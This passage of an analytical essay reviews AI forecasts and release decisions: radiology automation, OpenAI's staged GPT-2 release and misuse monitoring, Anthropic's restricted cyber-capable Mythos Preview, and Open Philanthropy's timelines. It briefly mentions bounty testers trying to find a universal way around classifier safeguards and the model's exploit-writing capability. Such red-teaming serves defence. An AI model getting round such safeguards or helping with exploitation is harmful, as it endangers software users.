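At average pay, those 5,000 people would earn about $2.9 billion a year. Society would not lose most of this, because they would be practising another kind of medicine. If their work in radiology were worth more than their work elsewhere by a fifth of their pay, the loss would be about $570 million a year, before counting the harm to patients from late diagnoses. Cutting the number of trainees by a fifth, instead of stopping training, would have cost about $114 million a year. Recovery would also be slow, since programmes that then took 10% more trainees than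 usual would need 50 years to replace the missing 5,000.

If Hinton had been right, continuing to train radiologists would have left up to 5,000 doctors with skills hospitals no longer needed. That would have been a serious waste, but the doctors could have retrained, and programmes could have reduced their intake once AI began to replace working radiologists. In the cost-loss model, training was a precaution against a shortage, and it was worth taking unless a surplus was very likely.

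### Whether the forecast sped up useful tools

A wrong forecast might still have done good by pushing hospitals to adopt AI sooner. Hinton has openly campaigned for faster adoption, and the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes his call for physicians to embrace the technology. The Swedish trial suggests that delaying adoption can harm patients, at least in breast screening.

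But adoption has been fairly modest. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of those who had begun trying it in radiology reported a high degree of success. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every finding. Issue Number One (2026) likewise reports that AI is not yet arriving fast enough to relieve heavy workloads.

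Hinton also probably deserves little credit for the tools that do help radiologists. Companies were selling detection software to hospitals long before 2016. Jeff Chang, who co-founded the start-up Rad AI in 2018, had spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies a night. His software saves radiologists close to an hour a shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. Chang told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of replacing radiologists "didn't really make sense to begin with".

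Cutting radiologist training would probably have slowed the adoption of AI, because hospitals need radiologists to test new tools and check their results. Better advice would have been to teach students to use AI. In the British survey, 78% of students said every medical student should have training in AI, but only 45 of the 484 had received any.

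## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI predicted that people might misuse GPT-2, a language model it had built that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more. The decision to release it was entirely OpenAI's, whereas Hinton had advised training programmes that he did not run and that ignored him. Because of this concern, OpenAI kept back the full model for nine months and published progressively larger versions in the meantime.

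### What OpenAI predicted

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It learned by predicting the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which listed four malicious uses the company could imagine for such models: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. The announcement also said that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

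OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It gave no probability, date or estimate of the damage. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people now associate with GPT-2, does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI's claim was much more modest than that phrase suggests, and easier to defend.

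Without the prediction, OpenAI would presumably have published everything in February, since it gave no other reason for holding the model back. Such counterfactuals are usually harder to judge.

### Four releases in nine months

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
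| May | 355 million | 23% | The risk was well below the full model's, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | OpenAI had seen little misuse and had learned about beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | There was still no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the text only slightly more credible than August's |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected outside researchers. It published the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019), after other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete test case, so by then the prediction of misuse had little to do with the timing.

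### What monitoring and outside studies found

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided potential misusers into people with few skills, people able to build a product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those working for governments. They then watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no working code and no campaign. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning itself may have briefly attracted the kind of interest that worried OpenAI.

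This monitoring could reveal little about the well-resourced groups, which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have the means and the motive. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking these groups. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. In the first study, the researchers picked the most readable outputs by hand. Readers rated stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. A second study selected stories with an automatic filter. On a ten-point credibility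 scale, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. Most of the improvement came with the 774-million-parameter version, so by August anyone could download a model nearly as convincing as the one OpenAI had not yet released.

A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This was evidence of what extremists could do with the model, but it did not establish whether any of them wanted to use it this way.

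Research on detecting machine-written text advanced during the delay, but not far enough. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, while OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9%. If a website received 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong.

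### Copies by other groups

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. No one had yet published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish one but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University later published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The delay therefore kept models of this size from the public for at least six months but less than the full nine.

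Those six months depended on other people's restraint. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, withheld some of its own models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged their release of Grover, a model that writes fake news for research purposes. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already published.

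### Why so little harm appeared

No large misuse campaign using GPT-2 seems to have come to light. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have prevented the harm, or the harm may have gone undetected.

If the delay was holding back misuse, misuse should have increased after each release, and most of all after the last one in November. OpenAI saw no significant move towards misuse after the May and August releases, and nothing conspicuous seems to have followed the November one. The delay could also have helped by giving defenders time to prepare, but the new detectors were not good enough to use alone. Online platforms mostly caught fake accounts through other signals they had used since before GPT-2 existed, such as many accounts sharing one internet address.

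The explanation that GPT-2 was too weak fits the evidence better, provided "weak" means weak compared with a hired writer. Readers believed GPT-2's stories, but for their first study Kreps and McCain had to choose three or four good outputs from every 20, and a propagandist who has to read 20 drafts to get three has not saved much labour. Solaiman and colleagues also thought that getting convincing messages consistently was still difficult without a lot of human supervision. The second Cornell study counts somewhat against this explanation, because its stories scored fairly well with no human selection. Most of the effort in a disinformation campaign may also have gone into accounts that platforms would not shut down, rather than into writing.

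If GPT-2 did little of the predicted harm because it was weak, stronger models should have done more, and in at least one area they have. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the volunteers who maintain free software have been flooded with worthless AI-generated bug reports. These reports resemble the automated fake content that OpenAI warned about, though the targets are different.

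Hidden harm is the hardest explanation to exclude, since OpenAI could not see the most capable groups. Someone could test for it by running a detector on archived posts from disinformation networks that platforms later exposed. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover, used as a detector, missed most of the machine-written text they gave it but almost never flagged human writing. Even if a detector like this flagged only 1% or 2% of a network's posts, that would be good reason to suspect a language model. The test would probably reveal mass use in 2019 and 2020, but not a few articles that a careful editor had cleaned up.

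The model's weakness therefore best explains the absence of mass misuse, though some small-scale misuse may have escaped notice. Of the possible explanations, the delayed release has the least evidence.

### Using a delay to buy information

Even if the delay prevented no harm, it could have been worthwhile because of what OpenAI learned. As an invented example, suppose publishing a model would bring $5 million in benefits but carry a 10% chance of misuse costing $100 million. Publishing immediately would lose $5 million on average, so a laboratory with no way to learn more should not publish the model.

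Now suppose the laboratory can publish a small version first, and that this will reveal whether people intend to misuse the full one. The delay reduces the benefits by $1 million, and misuse of the small version would do $10 million of damage. Nine times in ten, nobody misuses the small version, and the laboratory publishes the full model and gains $4 million. One time in ten, it sees misuse, loses $10 million and withholds the full model. The average result is a gain of $2.6 million (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10), compared with nothing for keeping the model secret.

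The example assumes that the small version is good enough to tempt the people who would misuse the large one. GPT-2's first version probably wasn't, so the lack of misuse in the spring was weak evidence about the full model. The 774-million-parameter version was a much better test, but OpenAI released the full model less than three months later. That left little time for misuse to appear, given that OpenAI thought malicious users would be slow to build tools around the model.

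In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its partners, could still change its plans for the full model. By November, such evidence was much less useful for that decision, because larger models were already public and OpenAI could have prevented little by acting on it. The delay was most useful in its first six months, and the last stage was mainly a demonstration.

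### Costs and the precedent

Most researchers had to wait up to nine months for the full model. OpenAI's partners got access earlier, after what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation. The Grover researchers argued that withholding large models could hurt defenders, because the best detector of Grover's writing was Grover itself. OpenAI's later work weakened that argument, since its most accurate detector of GPT-2's writing was built on a different kind of model.

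Opinion at the time was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered misuse before publishing. Others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The article quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release had not been particularly useful, because the work was "very easily replicable", but might set a useful precedent.

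*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as an attempt to buy time, and recommends that outside auditors examine models during such a period. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors could report bad results without fear of losing theirs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the standard options and notes that some still recommend it. Irene Solaiman wrote that paper and had also led OpenAI's report, so its support is not entirely independent. The paper also gives a discouraging example from 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

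Companies were slower to follow the precedent than researchers were to recommend it. According to The Decoder, the industry came to prefer testing a model and adding safeguards before releasing it. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2, even though people regularly recommend the practice to AI companies. In Weiss's terms, the influence on publication norms was mostly conceptual. OpenAI gave people a name and an example for an option they might not otherwise have considered, but it is hard to find a later release that would have gone differently without that example.

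### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who wrote the GPT-2 announcement with four others, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company declined to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic did not mention GPT-2 in its statement, but its reasoning was similar and, like OpenAI, it gave no probability. It predicted that models this good at finding and exploiting software flaws would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would not handle them safely, and that cyberattacks could become "much more frequent and destructive".

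Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software first. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview than it had been for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had examples of convincing text and had to imagine how they might lead to harm. Anthropic had found real flaws in software that millions of people use, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The maintainers fixed that flaw, which is good evidence that it was real. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while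 Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

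Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that making them widely available would probably force everyone to fix flaws much faster.

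The seven-month lead also gives a rough idea of how much time the restriction could provide. If the trend continued, other developers would reach the same level around November 2026, and possibly as early as July.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Fixes came more slowly in free software, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. He also called the project "a fantastic PR move".

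Later counts were not much better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixes among 26,153 reported discoveries in early autumn. Most of those discoveries had not yet reached a maintainer. The fixes were about 9% of the roughly 2,300 that had and were still considered valid, which is a fairer comparison. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 discoveries and 217 fixes by November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that these public records cover only free software and omit flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

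Too few people were available to check and repair the flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. A longer restriction would have helped only to the extent that people could check and repair more flaws in the extra months.

Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards. On 9 June, two months after the first announcement, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic had added separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around these safeguards, though the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The safeguards did not depend on volunteers and are probably the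 clearest benefit of the delay.

Repairing software is useful even if Anthropic overestimated the danger from AI, because human attackers can exploit old flaws too. OpenAI's delay had no comparable benefit. GPT-2 turned out to be a poor tool for propagandists, so the delay produced little of value besides the research on detection and the precedent it set.

The precedent also made it easier to dismiss a warning in 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused it of playing the media "like a fiddle" and reminded readers of 2019 (Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*). The developer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was probably justified this time. If software companies had learned from GPT-2 to ignore such warnings, the damage could easily have outweighed anything OpenAI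 learned during the nine-month staged release. There is little sign that the organisations that mattered most ignored the warning, since about 200 of them had joined Anthropic's project or were about to by early June.

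## The Biological Anchors forecast and Open Philanthropy's grants, 2020

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft forecast of when AI would transform the world economy. Her median estimate was about 2050, which many people who follow the subject now think was about twenty years too late. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 were deciding what to do with models they had already built, whereas Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying people to prepare for systems that did not exist yet. Its choice of grants could therefore depend much more on when it expected those systems to arrive.

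### How the forecast worked

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most people who heard the term pictured something far smaller. Cotra therefore defined it more precisely, as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

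Her method, known as Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and from that how much it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
3. Project how much computation the best-funded developer will be able to afford, from the falling price of chips and the growing willingness to spend.
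4. Find the year in which the affordable amount passes the required amount.

Computation here means the number of basic arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra made six guesses, each from a different biological comparison. Commenters quote her central estimates in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a long online argument about the forecast:

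| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed in 2020 | Better algorithms halve this every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's learning from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
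| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting up to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Cotra spread 90% of her confidence over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. This gave a probability for every year, with the median around 2050.

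A simplified version of the last step shows which inputs matter most. Let R be the computation required, A the amount a developer can afford today, and g the yearly growth in "effective" computation, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms. The wait in years is then:

t = log(R/A) / log(g)

Suppose R is a trillion times A, which is about the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. If g is 3.6, the wait is about 22 years. If R is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years. But if g is 10.7, the wait falls to 12 years. Cotra's model gave later dates because it capped the gains from algorithms and eventually limited spending by the size of the world economy.

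Critics understandably concentrated on R, since the evolution anchor attributes nearly all its computation to nematode worms. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same answer as all six. Whether that means the method was sound or Cotra was lucky, the serious mistake was in g.

### Where the error was

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who had compared the expected growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates, based on data since 2020 and on companies' plans:

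| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency gained from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The other two expected values imply the 2.8 figure.) Over five years the gap compounds to a factor of more than 200. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of it comes from algorithms. Cotra predicted company spending and the fall in chip prices well, but she didn't account for longer training runs.

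Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the oldest one halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that this was too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving a narrow benchmark but not on improving a system nobody has built. She therefore used a halving time of two to three and a half years. She warned readers, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

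The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it accounts for only about a third of the error on algorithms. A 16-month halving time means a gain of 68% a year, but the actual gain was about 200%. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slow on tasks that have become easy. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy by 2019.

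Alexander's corrected date of about 2030 comes from a later version of the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a revision that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030, another thirteen years earlier. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in Yudkowsky's thread, considers the lack of feedback from AI to AI research the main fault in the original model. He may turn out to be right about the final date, but this fault can't explain why progress was faster than the model predicted between 2020 and 2025 if Alexander is right that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

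One of the forecast's faults was visible without hindsight. Cotra gave readers a tool for changing her assumptions, but her model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed the forecast in 2022, thought it was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers rather than ranges. An input that Cotra had barely researched should have had a very wide range, which would have put more probability on early dates.

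Nobody can grade the main prediction yet. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, a forecast of under 10% will get a Brier score above 0.81, and if it doesn't, the score will be below 0.01. In a reply in Yudkowsky's thread, the researcher Matthew Barnett still put the median for Cotra's demanding definition at about 2045. That is now at the late end of informed opinion. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses a forecast of 2045, for the full automation of remote work, as its example of a long timeline. But the error in the growth rate is already clear, regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

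### The decision to enter the field

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, four years before Cotra's draft. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%.

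Karnofsky had looked at surveys of AI researchers and found them weak, because most respondents seemed to answer without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three friends who were young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Relying on them was a risk, but they could explain their reasons in detail, while the surveys gave none.

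Unusually, Karnofsky also recorded at the time what he would have done if he had thought transformative AI less likely. He wrote that AI would "probably still be a focus area", but not such a high priority. By his account, the 10% figure determined how much effort Open Philanthropy put into AI, but probably not whether it worked on AI at all.

The reasoning holds up well. A 10% chance of something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is a good reason to prepare, especially when hardly anyone else is. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had found that the two best-known institutes working on the danger, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so a small foundation grant could change what the whole field could do.

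Cotra's forecast came four years after the decision, so it could not have caused it, and it did not lead Open Philanthropy to reverse it. In *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky gave a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His figure for 2036 had hardly changed after years of research and several long reports.

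### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, nevertheless thinks the forecast did serious damage. In December 2025 he wrote that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views on the timing and danger of AI, that these views were "in control of funding", and that the foundation had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His examples were Cotra's 30-year median and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the outlook in these two reports would decide MIRI's chances of a grant.

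He asked insiders to prove him wrong with evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had directed substantial sums or had the foundation's reputation behind them. Showing that staff had been free to disagree would not be enough.

He also did not think the 10% figure excused anything. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing that, by expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week, while someone else shouts about lifeboats. On this view, a moderate forecast can be worse than no forecast if it calms people who were about to act.

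Yudkowsky accepted that whether it calmed anyone depends on what they would have done otherwise. He doubted that Open Philanthropy had made people take MIRI more seriously, and thought only ChatGPT had changed their minds. But it is hard to believe many people were about to act on MIRI's warnings in 2016. One commenter had heard that the academics whom Open Philanthropy consulted had dismissed MIRI as cranks.

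### What the insiders replied

Shah agreed with part of the charge. He wrote in Yudkowsky's thread that if anyone had to attribute beliefs to the whole organisation in 2020, a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin would be fair. But he thought those beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders trying to reduce the risk usually concentrate on the possibility that AI comes soon, because they have the best chance of changing the outcome in that case.

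Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, went further and judged that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. He wrote that assuming AI was more than 30 years away would have "massively changed" what the foundation funded.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work until 2022, objected to judging decisions by predictions at all. He compared himself to a trader who must know whether to buy a share and how to limit losses, but doesn't need a full set of probabilities for its future price. He said he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 working out what Open Philanthropy should do if transformative AI were ten, five or even three years away. He now puts the chance of it arriving by about 2031 above 50%, and still thinks that following the advice of people with shorter timelines would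 often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more technical research and less policy work, and some wanted the foundation to fund almost anything that could absorb the money.

None of these sources is neutral. Karnofsky was defending his own record, Shah had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and Yudkowsky's institute had applied for its grants. But Karnofsky's 2016 post supports the insiders, because it ties the priority of the whole programme to the chance of AI within 20 years.

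A forecast of 2034, which now looks much better than Cotra's 2050, existed three years before she circulated her report. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that in 2017 eight people, most of them well-known staff there, privately drew their probabilities for AGI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people around Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

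This supports both sides. Open Philanthropy could have learned of a better estimate by asking people it already knew. But it was also funding them through grants to the institute in 2017, 2018 and 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long timelines kept everyone else from getting funding.

Yudkowsky suspected a subtler kind of influence, in which applicants learn what a funder believes and write what it wants to hear. Shah's experience counts against this. An Open Philanthropy employee once refused to tell him their opinion on a question so that grantees would not adapt to it, which frustrated him. But a commenter pointed to the foundation's write-up of a grant to MIRI, which reportedly said that any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million would have been reasonable and that the foundation chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The $1 million difference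 was about equal to MIRI's 2015 budget. If this is right, the foundation's concern about appearances cost MIRI a lot of money, but that is a separate problem from having the wrong timeline.

### What the grant records show

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed 37 grants the foundation had made at least partly to improve how companies and governments handle AI. Twenty were made before 2020, so Cotra's draft could not have influenced them. The other 17 are from 2020, and she did not circulate the draft until September.

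Some of the grants went to slow investments in people, such as scholarships and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Others paid for work that governments could use quickly, including advice from Washington think tanks and studies of how to be confident that an AI system will behave as intended. Open Philanthropy also made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, which makes more sense for a funder who thinks the current leading laboratories may matter than for one who is confident that AI is decades away.

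Open Philanthropy said it was cautious about policy mainly because of another uncertainty, whether a given policy would help or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards. The foundation gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and no effect otherwise, for an average of 40 units. If the grant also had a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 20. Expecting a shorter timeline would not have helped the foundation identify harmful policies, though it would have made identifying them more urgent.

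The list does not settle whether Shlegeris is right about where most of the money went, because it omits the grant amounts, the timeline each grant was based on, and purely technical research. A better test would be to count the applications that Open Philanthropy rejected between 2018 and 2022 because the work would be useful only if AI came soon.

### An invented example

A funder can have the wrong timeline and still make some of the right choices. Suppose, as an invented example, that a foundation has $10 million and three ways to spend it:

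- global health, which would do $33 million worth of good whenever AI arrives
- slow field-building for AI safety, such as scholarships, which would do $90 million worth of good if transformative AI comes within 15 years, when few others will have prepared, and $30 million if it comes later
- urgent work, such as methods for testing the next generation of models, which would do $170 million worth of good if AI comes within 15 years and only $10 million if it comes later

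The average value of each choice depends on the chance that AI comes within 15 years:

| Chance of AI within 15 years | Global health | Field-building | Urgent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $33m | $30.6m | $11.6m |
| 10% | $33m | $36m | $26m |
| 30% | $33m | $48m | $58m |

The foundation should enter the field if the chance is above 5%, so forecasts of 10% and 30% lead to the same decision. But it should switch from field-building to urgent work if the chance reaches 20%, so the two forecasts lead to different decisions about which work to support.

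Suppose the true chance is 30% and the foundation believes it is 10%. The foundation enters the field and chooses scholarships, which do $48 million worth of good on average. With the correct forecast it would have done $58 million, so the error costs $10 million. But if it would otherwise have given the money to global health, the wrong forecast still improved its decision by $15 million, compared with $25 million for the correct one.

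In effect, the insiders argue that urgent work is worth more than $170 million when AI comes soon. If it were worth $290 million, urgent work would average $38 million at a 10% chance and would beat field-building at both probabilities, so the error would cost nothing. A foundation that did not know which probability was right could also split its money equally. At the original values, that would cost it $5 million compared with the best choice at either probability, while putting everything into the wrong option would cost $10 million.

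### Which choices the error affected

The error did not affect Open Philanthropy's decision to enter the field, and it probably had little effect on technical research grants. Shah and Shlegeris give the same good reason for this, though their accounts are not independent, since Shah referred readers to Shlegeris's for the details. The effect on field-building grants is less clear. A student who won a policy scholarship in 2020 could be advising a government well before 2030, so only the slowest investments, such as new university departments, would have come too late.

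A wrong timeline could have done the most harm by leading a funder to spend at the wrong speed. In another invented example, a foundation that wants to spend $3 billion evenly before AI arrives would spend $100 million a year if it expected to have 30 years, and $300 million a year if it expected to have ten. Soon after finishing her draft, Cotra described in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from early 2021, how she was trying to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. A funder needs that sort of estimate to decide whether to spend now or save.

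Karnofsky rejects the idea that the foundation should have tried to give away as much money as it could, even if AGI is now only a year away. Shah recalls that few projects meant to spread concern about short timelines were ready to fund in 2020. Open Philanthropy wrote that year that its annual spending on AI governance depended on staff time and on which opportunities turned up. But staff time was partly the foundation's own choice. If it had expected AI around 2030, it could have hired more people to look for grants in 2018 or 2020, and it might have had to create some of the missing opportunities itself. It is reasonable to suspect that the long timeline slowed spending somewhat, but nobody has demonstrated it. Internal hiring plans and budgets from those years would show whether anyone argued for a slower pace because AI was a long way off.

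The forecast also reached people who had never applied for a grant. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the draft's conclusions widely because they did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Open Philanthropy says it has no such view. Readers still treated the forecast as important. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to the announcement, and Shah recalls that some communities deferred heavily to the foundation's opinions.

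Some readers got more from the method than from the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later used related models in *AI 2027*, called the draft the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing the numbers he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 only gives users back what they already believe. Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his mind. If so, the model was useful to him in a way the published median was not, because he learned from it which quantities to argue about.

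The effect on readers who took 2050 at face value depends on what they believed before. Many people in 2020 thought advanced AI was a century away or impossible, and Cotra's forecast would have moved them a long way in the right direction. Even superforecasters expected much less spending than she did. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100 million, while Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. The forecast could have misled people who already expected advanced AI in the 2030s and gave up that view because a well-funded report disagreed.

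People close to Open Philanthropy may also have kept better forecasts to themselves. A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two such people said they took short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so openly would persuade others to start building AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. This fear was sensible after the founding of OpenAI, but the confidentiality meant that the public heard less about short timelines than insiders did, at a time when some listeners were choosing careers.

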